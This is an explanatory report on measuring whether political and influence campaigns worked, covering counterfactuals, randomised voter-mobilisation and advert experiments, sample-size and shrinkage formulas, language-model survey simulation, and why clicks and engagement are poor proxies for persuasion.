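# Measuring whether influence campaigns and political strategies actually worked

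## What it means to say that a campaign worked

An influence campaign is an organised effort to change what people think or do. Parties run campaigns to win votes, companies and charities run them to influence legislation or raise money, and armies run them to persuade enemy soldiers to surrender. Campaign evaluation means finding out whether such an effort had the effect claimed for it. Its methods come mostly from medicine, advertising research and political science. In all three fields, the people who pay for a campaign can see what happened but not what would have happened without it.

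### The missing comparison

That unseen outcome is the counterfactual. If Y₁ is the outcome with the campaign and Y₀ is the outcome without it, the treatment effect is Y₁ − Y₀, usually averaged over a group of people. A campaign worked if this difference is real and goes the way its sponsor wanted. *Start with the End* (Jasper, Puttonen and colleagues, 2023), a study for the Royal Netherlands Army, points out that an audience cannot be both exposed and not exposed to a message. Evaluators therefore never observe both outcomes for the same person and can only estimate the counterfactual.

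Comparing turnout with last time gives only a rough estimate of a campaign's effect. If turnout rose from 46% to 50%, some or all of the four-point increase might have happened without the campaign. Jasper and colleagues allow this comparison when money is short. *Maps Without Destinations?* (Langlois-Berthelot and Janin, 2026), a paper from the think tank of the French business school SKEMA, describes the same problem in crisis communication. When an institution answers a hostile rumour and the rumour dies down, the answer may have stopped it, but the news may also have moved on, the platform may have deleted the accounts behind it, or people may have kept spreading it in private channels where nobody was counting.

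Having an effect is also different from reaching a goal. If a candidate loses by three points but would have lost by six without the campaign, the campaign worked even though the candidate lost. A campaign had no effect on the margin if the candidate won by ten points and would have won by ten anyway. Most of this report is about measuring effects, because it is usually easy to check whether a campaign reached its goal.

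"Without the campaign" can also mean more than one thing. The usual baseline is no campaign at all, but a sponsor choosing between a leaflet and a phone call wants to compare the two. Langlois-Berthelot and Janin insist on including silence among the options, because a campaign can have a negative effect, as when a public denial spreads a rumour to people who had never heard it.

### From delivery to office

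Between a message and a result lies a chain of outcomes, and a claim of success can rest on any link.

| Link | What an evaluator can count | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Letters posted, adverts bought, calls made | Little, if the records are honest |
| Reach | People to whom the message was shown | Duplicate and fake accounts |
| Engagement | Clicks, likes, comments, shares | Many who react agreed already |
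| Opinion | Answers to survey questions | Answers may be insincere or short-lived |
| Action | Petitions signed, money given, meetings attended | Effects are often small, records scattered |
| Votes | Turnout records, local results | The ballot is secret |
| Office or policy | Who won, which law passed | It happens once and has many causes |

Each link matters more to the sponsor than the one before, since clicks are useful only for what they lead to. Each is also generally harder to measure and to trace back to the campaign. People drop out at every step, for example by ignoring a message they see, or by believing it but doing nothing.

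Langlois-Berthelot and Janin base their paper on the resulting gap between visibility and effect. In their account, counts of messages, accounts and shares describe what is circulating, and attention, belief and stated agreement describe how people received it, but only changes in what people do, measured against the counterfactual, count as influence. They call measuring circulation "monitoring" and measuring changes in behaviour "evaluation", and think that most organisations are good at the first and poor at the second. The paper is an argument and presents no new data. Its line between opinion and behaviour is also blurry, because it lists trust in an institution as a behaviour. But the distinction between visibility and effect seems right, even for campaigns that aim to change opinion, because a message can get a million views without changing anyone's mind.

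How much a campaign changes people's opinions can be a poor guide to how much it changes what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk with British adults about real petitions, while a control group talked with an AI about something neutral. In the second experiment, the persuasive conversations raised petition signing by 19.7 percentage points and also changed opinions. But the versions of the conversation that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one, was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second. Filling the conversation with facts about the issue ranked among the best strategies for changing opinions but came last for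 signatures.

Correlations based on only fifteen and eight points could miss a moderate relation, and the strategies in the second experiment differed little in the signatures they won, which makes one harder to detect. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports a result that points the other way. AI beat professional canvassers both at changing attitudes and at getting people to give real money to charity. Perhaps opinion change is a fair guide to which persuader is stronger but not to which message is. Either way, a measured change in opinion does not establish that people acted differently.

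### People who answer the phone

The past is a poor stand-in for the counterfactual, and comparing people whom the campaign reached with people whom it missed can also be badly misleading. *Comparing Experimental and Matching Methods Using a Large-Scale Voter Mobilization Experiment* (Arceneaux, Gerber and Green, 2005) shows this with an experiment run before the 2002 American midterm elections. The researchers randomly picked about 60,000 registered voters in Iowa and Michigan, and two commercial phone banks called them with a short non-partisan reminder to vote. More than 1.8 million other voters got no call. The callers reached 42% of their list, and after the election the researchers checked public records to see who had voted.

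Turnout among people who took a phone bank's call about civic duty was 6.2 points higher than among everyone else, after adjusting for state and how competitive the district was. The phone bank could truthfully report that figure, but it doesn't show that the calls raised turnout. People who take these calls may be at home more, more settled, or more dutiful, and people like that vote more whether or not anyone calls them. This is confounding, in which a third factor affects both who receives the campaign and how they act. *When campaigns call, who answers?* found a similar gap among people on campaigns' call lists, where those who answered were 5.9 to 6.8 points more likely to vote.

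Randomisation solves this problem. A random draw decides who goes on the call list, so the people on and off it are alike on average in age, habits, sense of duty and everything else, including traits nobody recorded. The researchers compared everyone on the list, including those who never picked up, with everyone off it. Most people on the list were not reached, which diluted the difference, so the researchers divided it by the share who were reached (0.418). This gave an estimated effect of 0.4 of a percentage point on those who took the call, assuming that unanswered calls had no effect.

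Arceneaux and colleagues tested whether statistical methods could correct the simple comparison. Adjusting for age, sex, place and past voting lowered its estimate from 6.2 to 2.7. Matching each person reached with unreached people who had the same characteristics gave estimates more than five times the experimental one. Matching also made the phone bank that tried fewer times to reach people look substantially more effective than the other, although the experiment found no significant difference between them. With fewer attempts, that phone bank presumably reached mainly the people who were easiest to reach. The researchers note that matching may do better elsewhere, but without an experiment to check against, an evaluator usually can't tell whether it has.

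### How many people it takes

Randomisation removes bias, but two random groups will still rarely vote at exactly the same rate, even if nobody campaigns. The standard error is the typical size of this chance error in an estimate. In the phone study it was 0.5 points, which is larger than the estimated effect. The 95% confidence interval runs about two standard errors either side of the estimate, here from −0.6 to 1.3. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true effect. This interval is compatible with the calls having no effect or helping slightly, but not with an effect of 6.2 points.

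A study may also be too small to find an effect that is really there. Statistical power is the probability that it finds one of a given size. Researchers commonly aim for 80%, and they test at the 5% level, which means that a campaign with no effect will produce a false alarm in one study out of twenty. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, a guide for surgeons, give the formula for comparing the averages of two equal groups:

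**n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / difference²**

The variance measures how much the outcome differs from person to person, and the difference is the smallest effect worth finding. The standard error of a difference between two groups of size n is √(2 × variance / n). To pass the 5% test, an estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly that large, half of all studies would fail the test by chance. If it were another 0.84 standard errors from zero, 80% would pass. Setting the difference equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives the formula.

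In an invented example, a charity wants to post a reminder letter before a local election in which half the voters normally turn out, and it hopes to raise turnout by one percentage point, or 0.01. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is p × (1 − p), where p is the share who say yes, so here it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The charity therefore needs 2 × 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01² = 39,200 people who get the letter and another 39,200 who don't.

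If the charity only wants to know whether the letter raises the share of people who tell a survey that they intend to vote, and expects that share to rise five points from about 50%, the same formula gives 1,568 people per group. This smaller sample is much of the reason why message tests, which compare survey answers after people have seen different messages, are so much cheaper than tests on real votes. Halving the effect quadruples the required sample, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. If half the households throw the letter away unread, and it would have added one point among those who read it, the average effect is half a point and the charity needs 156,800 people per group.

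If the charity goes ahead with 1,000 in each group, the standard error is about 2.2 points, and it has roughly a 7% chance of detecting the letter's one-point effect. It will most likely find no significant effect, which is weak evidence that the letter does nothing. A significant result would be worse, because only an estimate of at least 4.4 points can pass the test, and that is more than four times the true effect.

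This seems to have happened in website design. A published claim that rounding the corners of a website's buttons and other elements raised clicks by 55% was based on 919 visits. In *Power Analysis is Essential*, Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026) tested the claim in three experiments with roughly two to three million users each. They found increases of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none of them clearly different from zero. They calculated that even if the true gain were 2%, a statistically significant result from a test as small as the original would exaggerate it about 28 times on average.

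Measuring effects further down the chain takes larger samples. *Measuring the Effects of Advertising*, by Lewis, Rao and Reiley, gives an example with figures typical of retail experiments at Yahoo. Customers spend $7 on average over two weeks, and a good advertising campaign would add 35 cents. But most people buy nothing and a few spend a lot, so the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is $75. By the formula above, the retailer needs about 720,000 customers in each group. With 200,000 in total, by the paper's calculation, it would miss a campaign earning a 25% return about three times in four. Waiting longer to catch delayed purchases tends to make the effect harder to detect, because ordinary shopping adds noise faster than the advert adds sales. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) reports on 25 real experiments, most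 of which reached millions of customers. The median confidence interval for the return on the money was over 100 percentage points wide, which is the difference between a 50% loss and a 50% gain.

### Cheap checks

Those costs help explain why people settle for less rigorous methods. In 2008 the president of comScore, a company that sells advertising data, said it was "straightforward" to measure an online advert's effect on sales by finding out who saw it and comparing their purchases with everyone else's. This repeats the phone bank's mistake, and a bigger sample does not fix it. In the phone study, the wrong estimate of 6.2 points was more precise than the experiment's estimate, with a standard error of 0.3 compared with 0.5.

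Small effects make the problem worse. In the retail example, the advert accounts for about five millionths of the variation in what people spend, so even a slight difference in shopping habits between people who saw it and people who didn't would outweigh its effect. Such a difference usually exists because platforms deliberately show adverts to the people most likely to respond. Kohavi and colleagues warn that the same problem affects even comparisons of two adverts on Google's advertising system, which can look like experiments but do not assign people at random.

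Simple checks are useful mostly for ruling out an effect. If the letters never left the warehouse, they changed no votes, and an invoice or a photograph of the warehouse is enough to show that. But proof that every letter arrived doesn't show how much the letters affected turnout, or even whether they raised or lowered it.

The formula doesn't help at the last link, because an election or a vote in parliament happens only once and there is no comparison group without the campaign. For such cases, Langlois-Berthelot and Janin propose simulating a population and comparing how it behaves with and without the campaign. They accept that these models still need to be validated, first on past cases and then on forecasts recorded in advance. Until then, the accuracy of the estimated effect depends on the modeller's guess about Y₀.

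## Testing messages on random samples before they are used

A campaign can run an experiment on its adverts before it pays to air them. These message tests are now common in close American races. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) reports that Swayable, one company that sells them, tested adverts for Democratic candidates in 20 of the 36 House races that a leading forecaster called toss-ups in 2022, and in every toss-up Senate race in 2020 and 2022.

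### One test from start to finish

A campaign sends Swayable several videos and names the population it cares about, such as voters in one state. The company recruits people online and asks about their age, gender, party and so on. These questions should come before the video, because an advert could change the answers. The researchers who analysed the results left out spammers, duplicates, people from the wrong state and people who failed an attention check. The remaining sample is not a perfect cross-section of voters, but the groups are still comparable because people are assigned to them at random. The result is misleading only if people who take online surveys react to adverts differently from people who don't.

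Each person then watches a randomly assigned video, either one of the campaign's adverts or a placebo, which is a public service film on a topic like smoking or texting while driving. Everyone does the same task, so the groups differ systematically only in the political content they saw.

Immediately afterwards, everyone rates how likely they are to vote for the candidate from 0 to 10, which the researchers convert to a scale from 0 to 100. An advert's estimated effect is the average answer among its viewers minus the average among placebo viewers. A one-point effect is therefore a small shift in how likely people say they are to vote for the candidate, although the results are similar if each person is counted simply as for or against.

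The researchers also adjust for what people said before the video. They do this to reduce noise, not to remove confounding as in the phone bank study, because the random draw has already done that. A lifelong Republican will give a Democrat a low score after almost any video, and removing that predictable part leaves less variation to hide the advert's effect. If earlier answers account for three-quarters of the variance, the test needs only a quarter as many people.

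If an irritating advert drives the candidate's opponents to close the survey, the remaining viewers will look persuaded even if the advert changed no one's mind. Swayable kept no record of most people who left, but its engineers reconstructed the data for 22 of the 2020 tests. About 4% of people left after the video, and the advert significantly affected who finished in only one test, which is about what chance would produce. In the 2018 tests, placebo viewers chose "no opinion" more often than advert viewers did, probably because they had never heard of the candidates. Dropping those answers may have shifted all the estimates in a test up or down together, so the average effects for 2018 are less trustworthy than the differences between adverts.

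### How much adverts differ

Hewitt and colleagues analysed 146 of these experiments, covering 617 adverts from 51 campaigns and more than 500,000 respondents. They had every test of a candidate advert that met their criteria, so no campaign could withhold unfavourable results. All the adverts supported Democrats or attacked Republicans.

| Election | Average effect on vote choice | Standard deviation of true effects |
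|---|---|---|
| 2018, races below the presidency | 2.3 points | 1.5 points |
| 2020, races below the presidency | 1.2 points | 0.5 points |
| 2020, presidential race | 0.8 points | 0.3 points |

The last column shows heterogeneity, meaning how much the adverts' true effects differ. The spread of the raw estimates would overstate it, because the estimates would vary by chance even if all the adverts were equally good. The variance of the estimates is roughly the variance of the true effects plus the square of the standard error. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 1.12 points and each has a standard error of 1 point, the variance of the true effects is about 1.25 − 1 = 0.25, so their standard deviation is about 0.5 points. This calculation estimates how much the adverts differ overall, but it doesn't identify which ones are good.

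An average can also hide differences between audiences. An advert that does little overall might work very well on independents, or in the final week, and do harm elsewhere. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck looked for such patterns during the 2016 presidential election. In each of 29 weeks between March and November, they showed a new sample of 1,000 or 2,000 Americans either current campaign adverts or a car insurance advert. In total they ran 59 experiments on 49 adverts with 34,000 people.

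The average effect on vote choice was 0.7 points, close to what Hewitt and colleagues found for 2020, but the standard error was just as large. Attack adverts worked about as well as positive ones, and outside groups' adverts about as well as candidates'. Living in a battleground state made little difference, and independents were no easier to persuade than partisans. The same advert worked about equally well when tested in different weeks. Democrats may have responded more to pro-Democratic adverts than to pro-Republican ones, though Republicans showed no matching preference, and effects on vote choice may have shrunk as the election approached.

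Coppock and colleagues put the standard deviation of true effects on vote choice at 2 points, larger than any of the three standard deviations in the table. If that figure were right and the effects followed a bell curve around 0.7, more than a third of the adverts would have backfired. More likely, the groups, often of about 250 people, were too small to measure the spread well. A formal test could not rule out that every advert had the same effect on vote choice, though the researchers do not treat this as proof that they did.

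The findings of the two studies, both of which Coppock worked on, conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The earlier study tested whether a small average effect hid a large effect for some combination of advert and audience, and found little sign of one. The later study found that adverts' effects vary a lot relative to their average. Both findings can be true if one advert moves voters by half a point and another by one point.

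Coppock and colleagues also show how a false theory of persuasion could arise. If journals had published only their statistically significant results on how favourably people saw the candidates, readers would have seen one large positive effect late in the campaign and three negative ones, and might have theorised about what made those weeks special. These four results look like chance when considered alongside all the other experiments.

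### Guessing the winner

Adverts need testing because their visible features are an unreliable guide to how well they work. Hewitt and colleagues had research assistants rate the adverts on features that academics or consultants think matter, including tone, facts, emotion, the choice of speaker, production quality and how "pushy" the advert was. Only one of 39 comparisons across elections showed a consistent, significant link between a feature and larger effects. Pushier adverts did more for a candidate's favourability in both 2020 settings, but not for vote choice. Depending on the election, the main features together explained between none and about a third of the variation in effects on vote choice. Features that predicted success in 2018 failed to do so in 2020.

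Their explanation is that voters interpret an advert in light of everything else they have heard. Praising a candidate's experience may help after an opponent has attacked it but do nothing otherwise. Selection probably matters too, because campaigns don't make adverts at random. If a campaign goes negative only when it has damaging material, and positive only when it has an appealing candidate, the two kinds of advert could do equally well on average even though the choice mattered every time. The results therefore show that knowing an advert's tone doesn't help much in predicting its effect, not that tone is irrelevant.

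*Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) tested whether practitioners have a feel for persuasion that no checklist captures. The study used 172 written messages on 21 issues. The messages came from real sources such as voter guides and politicians' social media accounts, according to Yale University's press release, *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024). One message was that 66% of Americans supported legal marijuana. The researchers measured the messages' effects on 23,167 people, then asked 1,524 practitioners and 21,247 members of the public to predict those effects.

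Practitioners and laypeople both did barely better than chance. Laypeople overestimated the messages' effects, but once the researchers allowed for this, practitioners were not meaningfully better. Neither long experience nor expertise on the issue helped. Cosmos' *No-one is good at judging spin* reports that 65% of the practitioners had worked in politics for more than a decade and 91% had helped to develop political messages. Nearly three-quarters were Democrats, so the result is weaker evidence about Republican consultants.

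Each message received fewer than 400 answers on average, so the measured effects contain a good deal of chance error, and some predictions that looked wrong may have been right. But that error affected professionals and laypeople alike, so it doesn't easily explain why the professionals had so little advantage.

Experts did better in other studies. In *Academics are more specific and practitioners more sensitive forecasting interventions*, 1,181 people forecast the results of a very large experiment on reducing hostility between parties and support for undemocratic practices. Academics and practitioners both forecast more accurately than the public, and practitioners were better at picking the interventions that worked best. *Politicizing mask-wearing* also found that experts predicted the effects of seven messages about masks better than laypeople did, though every group expected larger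 effects than the messages had. Perhaps experts can tell a promising kind of intervention from a hopeless one, but not which of several professionally written paragraphs is slightly better. Campaigns choosing between finished adverts usually have to judge small differences of that kind.

### The winner's score

The differences a campaign wants to find between adverts are very hard to detect. Suppose two adverts differ by half a percentage point in their effect on a yes-or-no vote question, and opinion is evenly split. The campaign needs about 157,000 people per advert to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If prior opinions account for three-quarters of the variance in answers, adjusting for them cuts this to about 39,000. The groups in Swayable's archive averaged roughly 650 people.

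A campaign can still choose between two adverts without proving which is better. Suppose the adverts differ by half a point and the average answer for each has a standard error of 1 point, which takes 2,500 viewers per advert, or 625 after the same adjustment. The campaign will then pick the better advert about 64% of the time. That is poor evidence but better than tossing a coin, and the campaign loses only half a point if it picks the worse advert.

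The winner's score is misleading if taken at face value. Suppose a campaign tests ten adverts whose true effects have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and each estimate again has a standard error of 1 point. Chance error in the placebo group doesn't affect the comparison, because it moves all ten estimates together. The measured effects then have a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 1²), or about 1.12 points. The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the apparent winner's measured effect will on average be about 1.7 points above that of the average advert.

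Most of that lead is luck. An advert can come first because it is good or because its viewers happened to be friendly to the candidate, and in a small test the second accounts for more of the variation. The usual correction pulls each estimate back towards the average:

**best estimate = average + [τ² / (τ² + SE²)] × (measured effect − average)**

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true effects and SE is the standard error of each estimate. The fraction in brackets is the share of the variation between estimates that reflects real differences between adverts. In this example it is 0.25 / 1.25, or one-fifth, so the winner's true lead is on average about 0.3 points. Statisticians call this correction shrinkage.

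In the earlier example of the website buttons, paying attention only to statistically significant results exaggerated the effect. Picking the highest of several noisy scores causes a similar exaggeration, even without a significance test. An honest agency that reports its best advert's raw result will therefore almost always promise too much, and the exaggeration tends to grow as the agency tests more adverts at a given sample size.

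If all the adverts have equal sample sizes, shrinkage doesn't change their order, so the apparent winner is still the best one to run, but the campaign should expect a much smaller lead than the test shows. With four times as many people per advert, the winner's apparent lead would fall to 1.1 points and its true lead would rise to 0.5. A perfect test would find a lead of 0.8. The size of the real differences between adverts matters as much as the sample size. The original test would pick a winner with a true lead of about 1.9 points given the spread that Hewitt and colleagues found in 2018, but only about 0.1 given the spread in the 2020 presidential race.

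The formula needs a value for τ, and ten adverts are too few to estimate it well. An evaluator can take one from an archive like Swayable's, preferably from a similar election. The evaluator can also test the winner again on new people. The second result isn't biased in this way, because nobody used it to pick the winner.

### What a small difference is worth

Whether a true lead of a few tenths of a point is worth paying for depends on the average effect and the budget. Hewitt and colleagues call the differences between adverts small because even the largest standard deviation of advert effects in their table is only 3% of the standard deviation of a yes-or-no vote. But the standard deviation of advert effects is also, on average, about half the average effect, so it is not unusual for an advert to be 50% more persuasive than its average rival.

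Earlier research estimated that television adverts cost about $200 for each vote they win. At that rate, spending $3 million on an average advert would win 15,000 votes, and spending it on an advert 50% more persuasive would win 22,500. Few viewers would respond differently, but the extra 7,500 votes could decide a very close race.

Testing takes money from airtime, so a campaign that spends a tenth of its budget on making and testing adverts needs its adverts to be about 11% more effective to break even. If the average effect is 1 point, the ten-advert test above improves on it by about 34%. In simulations of Senate campaigns with media budgets between $500,000 and $5 million, Hewitt and colleagues found that the best share to spend on testing was about 10% to 13%. The best share would be zero if adverts hardly differed in effect. Richer campaigns gained most, because they could afford larger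 tests and then show the best advert to more people. Hewitt and colleagues therefore worry that message testing increases the influence of money in elections.

Four of the eight researchers have a financial interest in Swayable, and Hewitt used to work there, so their recommendation to buy more tests deserves scrutiny. The other four did the analysis and had permission to publish whatever they found. A bigger worry is that the simulations assume every advert's effect shrinks by the same proportion in a real campaign, so that an advert that does 50% better in a survey also wins 50% more votes. The researchers know of nobody who has tested this assumption. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, estimate that campaign contact and advertising have an average effect of zero in general elections, and a 50% improvement on zero would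 win no extra votes.

There is better evidence that test results last for a while. Hewitt and colleagues reanalysed studies that had tested policy adverts twice, six months apart, and found that the adverts that did better the first time tended to do so again. So a message test seems to be a reasonable way to choose between adverts, but not to forecast how many votes the chosen one will win.

### Asking a model instead

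Much of the cost of a message test comes from recruiting people. A campaign could instead give a large language model a description of a voter and a message, ask how that voter would respond, and repeat this thousands of times for very little money. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) warns that people could use simulated publics to test manipulative messages at scale. How much this would help them depends on how accurate the simulated answers are.

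AI simulations of individual people are often inaccurate. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports on a study in which "digital twins", AI models of particular people, did not reproduce those people's views. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction of human social media* tested how well 27 models could predict the reactions of 1,511 Serbian adults to 56 invented posts. A Brazilian magazine article, Revista Bula's *IA já consegue prever o que você vai curtir nas redes*, gives the average accuracy as 70.7%. Always guessing the most common reaction would have scored 79.3%. A second experiment, which asked only whether people would like or dislike a post, found real but modest predictive ability.

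A message test only needs group averages, in which errors about individuals might cancel out. Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, reran 156 published psychology experiments on three language models and reproduced between 73% and 81% of the main effects, though the reproduced effects were usually too large. Even this accuracy may not help a campaign much, because most adverts help their candidate a little and the campaign needs to know which of two effective adverts is better by half a point. The models also did worse on interactions, where an effect depends on some other condition, reproducing only 46% to 63% of them.

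In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) used three small language models to simulate 59,508 people from 62 countries in a real experiment on 11 ways of changing climate attitudes and behaviour. The simulated answers were about as close to real people's answers as the predictions of ordinary regressions were. But the models' estimates of the treatment effects were off by about 9 points on a 100-point scale. That is twice the regressions' error and several times the effect of a typical political advert.

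The biggest errors were in predicting what people did rather than what they believed. Belief and action were only weakly correlated among the real participants (0.11), but more strongly in one model's simulated answers (0.39). When the researchers rewrote messages to reverse their persuasive force, the predicted effects on attitudes generally fell, as they should, but those on action changed in no consistent direction.

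The errors varied with the country, the outcome and the wording of the instructions to the model, so a campaign could not assume that they were the same for every message and left the ranking intact. An obvious safeguard is to choose the instructions that best reproduce real answers from people who have seen no message. When Li and Ji did this, the errors in the treatment effects grew in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome, in one case from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Instructions that led the models to reason through a psychological theory reduced the errors in eight of nine combinations, but a campaign choosing instructions for their realism would not reliably have picked them.

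Stronger models, or models trained for the task, may do better than these three. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million answers from 210 past experiments, and their best model's predictions for new studies were 36% closer to the distribution of real answers. But this measures how realistic the answers are, and Li and Ji found realism to be a poor guide to treatment effects. Training on past experiments may also prepare models poorly for the new messages that campaigns mostly want to test. According to *Snake Oil or Panacea?* (2026), language models often pick up accidental patterns in behavioural data, and their predictions can fail badly, or even get the direction of an effect wrong, under new experimental conditions.

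*The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) points out that a simulated experiment can be confounded even when the campaign assigns messages at random, a problem that a better model might not fix. In one test, the researchers specify a respondent's age and sex, put a leading statement before a survey question, and then ask the simulated person about traits such as race and citizenship. Reading a statement can't change a real person's race, but a model has to fill in whatever the description leaves out, and it may infer those traits from the message. If so, the two groups contain different kinds of people, and the comparison goes wrong for the same reason as the phone bank's.

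Simulated answers can still make a test on real people cheaper. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, van Loon and Kanopka (2026) use a model's predictions alongside human answers. The simplest version works like the adjustment for prior opinions. The evaluator predicts each participant's answer from what was known before the message, then compares how far the real answers in each group differ from the predictions. The more accurate the predictions, the more noise this removes and the fewer people the test needs. Poor predictions don't bias the result, because the estimate still comes from real people randomly assigned to different messages.

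## Reading clicks, shares and stated opinions

Once an advert is running, the platform reports its clicks, shares and viewing time at no extra cost, so many campaigns judge their adverts by these counts and skip the message test. A count used this way is a proxy measure, an easily counted substitute for the outcome that matters. Survey answers are also proxies if the sponsor wants signatures, money or votes.

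Some researchers also treat engagement as evidence that a campaign worked. In *What Makes Disinformation Ads Engaging?*, Silva, Giovanini and colleagues analysed 3,517 Facebook adverts that a Russian organisation bought around the 2016 American election, and used clicks to measure the adverts' effectiveness. How much the organisation spent on an advert and how long the advert ran were among the best predictors of clicks, so the number of clicks would partly reflect the budget even if every click came from a real person.

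### What a proxy has to predict

A convincing proxy can still mislead. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug approved because it reduced irregular heartbeats, which are associated with death from heart disease. In later trials, patients on the drug were more likely to die of heart disease.

Cancer researchers check a proxy in two ways, according to *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*. They ask whether patients who do well on the proxy also do well on the final outcome, and whether a treatment's effect on the proxy predicts its effect on the outcome. The first link helps a doctor give a prognosis, but judging a treatment by a proxy requires the second. The second link can hold for one disease and fail for another. Time without a relapse is a good proxy for survival in some colon cancer treatment, while tumour shrinkage is a poor one in most advanced solid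 tumours.

Clicks can also be related to support without measuring persuasion. In an invented example, 1,000 people see an advert, and 400 of them already support the candidate. The advert gets clicks from 80 of the supporters and 30 of the other 600 people. Supporters therefore make up 73% of those who click and only 36% of those who don't, which makes clicking look like a good sign of support. The campaign then tries a funnier headline, which doubles the clicks but changes nobody's mind. It also tries a new argument, which wins over 20 people without attracting any extra clicks.

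| Version | Clicks | Supporters afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 110 | 400 |
| Funnier headline | 220 | 400 |
| New argument | 110 | 420 |
| Both changes | 220 | 420 |

In every version, people who click are still far more likely to support the candidate than people who don't. But across the four versions the correlation between clicks and support is exactly zero, so the campaign can't use the click count to tell which version persuades. If the joke had also put off some undecided voters, the correlation would be negative.

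To find out whether two effects go together, an evaluator needs many past experiments that measured both. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, used 307 experiments on an online recommendation system. They define a proxy's quality as the correlation between its measured effect and the true effect on the outcome:

**quality = correlation of the true effects / √(1 + SE² / τ²)**

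As in the shrinkage formula, SE is the standard error of the measured effect and τ is the standard deviation of the true effects, but here both refer to effects on the proxy. Suppose a survey question's true effects have a correlation of 0.9 with those on donations, but its standard error is twice its τ. Its quality is then 0.40. Clicks with a true correlation of only 0.5 and a standard error of a quarter of their τ have a quality of 0.49, so they are the better guide in a small experiment, provided that the true correlation really is 0.5 and not zero. With sixteen times as many people, the survey question's quality rises to 0.80, while the quality of clicks barely changes.

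Chance can also create a link where none exists. If random assignment puts more supporters in one group, that group will click more and express more support even if the adverts did nothing. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Chou and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Netflix, shows that adding more experiments of the same size doesn't remove this error, and offers statistical corrections. A simpler safeguard is to split the people in each experiment at random and measure the effect on the proxy in one half and on the outcome in the other.

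Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, did this with 262 online experiments and 69 possible proxies for a slow business outcome. Proxies more closely related to the outcome across customers also tended to have effects that agreed more closely with the effects on the outcome, with a rank correlation of about 0.65. A link between individuals was therefore a useful clue there, unlike in the invented example, but nobody can know whether the same is true in a new setting without checking. A few experiments dominated the comparison, so for a typical proxy the 262 experiments together held about as much information as ten equally informative ones. A campaign would need a similar archive of adverts with measured effects on votes or donations, and few campaigns are likely to have one.

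### Eighteen videos

Coffman's *Viral Political Ads May Not Be As Persuasive As You Think*, published on the website of the message-testing company Swayable, describes the company's direct comparison of engagement and persuasion. Harmony Labs, a nonprofit that studies media influence, promoted 18 progressive videos on Facebook and recorded clicks, likes, shares and viewing time. Swayable showed 10,000 people either one of the videos or a placebo, then asked whether they agreed with the video's points and would act on them. The company found no correlation between engagement and opinion change.

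One of the most engaging videos, "Heartache", showed crying children being separated from their undocumented parents. The most conservative people who watched it showed less support than the control group for DACA, a programme that protects some immigrants who arrived as children. A sarcastic video on the same subject got far less engagement but raised support for DACA even among the most conservative viewers.

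The test dates from around 2018, and Swayable, the company that reports it, sells the alternative to engagement counts. The test was also small. If the sample divided evenly among the 18 videos and their control groups, each group had about 280 people, and the standard error of an effect on a yes-or-no question was about 4 points before any adjustment for earlier answers. If the videos' true effects had a standard deviation of 3 points, twice the largest spread that Hewitt and colleagues found among candidate adverts, noise in the opinion measure would reduce a true correlation of 0.5 between engagement and persuasion to about 0.3. That is below the 0.47 or so needed for statistical significance with 18 videos. Swayable also split the results by audience, which gives more data points but makes each one noisier. Its data give reason to doubt that engagement closely tracks persuasion, but the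 test could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

Nathaniel Lubin, who helped design the test, drew a milder conclusion in a Campaigns & Elections interview, *Are Your Digital Ads Persuading?* He thought the lack of correlation might be partly specific to this case, and that people who engage deeply with a brand's content might well be more influenced by it. The best videos overall were neither the most engaging nor the most persuasive, which makes sense if more engaging videos reach more people. A video that wins over 1% of 300,000 viewers gains more supporters than one that wins over 2% of 100,000.

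### More reactions, fewer donations

Donati and Song (2026) provide newer, independent evidence in *The Influence of the Vocal Few*. They showed posts by Color of Change, an American racial justice organisation, to about a million Facebook users. The posts differed only in the comments underneath. Some had none, while others had supportive comments, opposing comments or one of each, all written by real users. Compared with no comments, opposing comments raised the number of reactions, comments and shares by about 43% and link clicks by 15%, so each click and interaction cost less.

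In a parallel survey experiment, similar opposing comments made people's views of the organisation and its issues less progressive, and cut their donations to it by 7.2%. A campaign manager looking only at Facebook's figures would have concluded that the opposing comments improved the posts.

When the researchers first advertised the posts to collect comments, people in conservative areas commented more often than people in progressive areas but clicked "like" and the other reaction buttons less often. Most of the comments were hostile. The number of comments on a political post may therefore mostly measure opposition to it.

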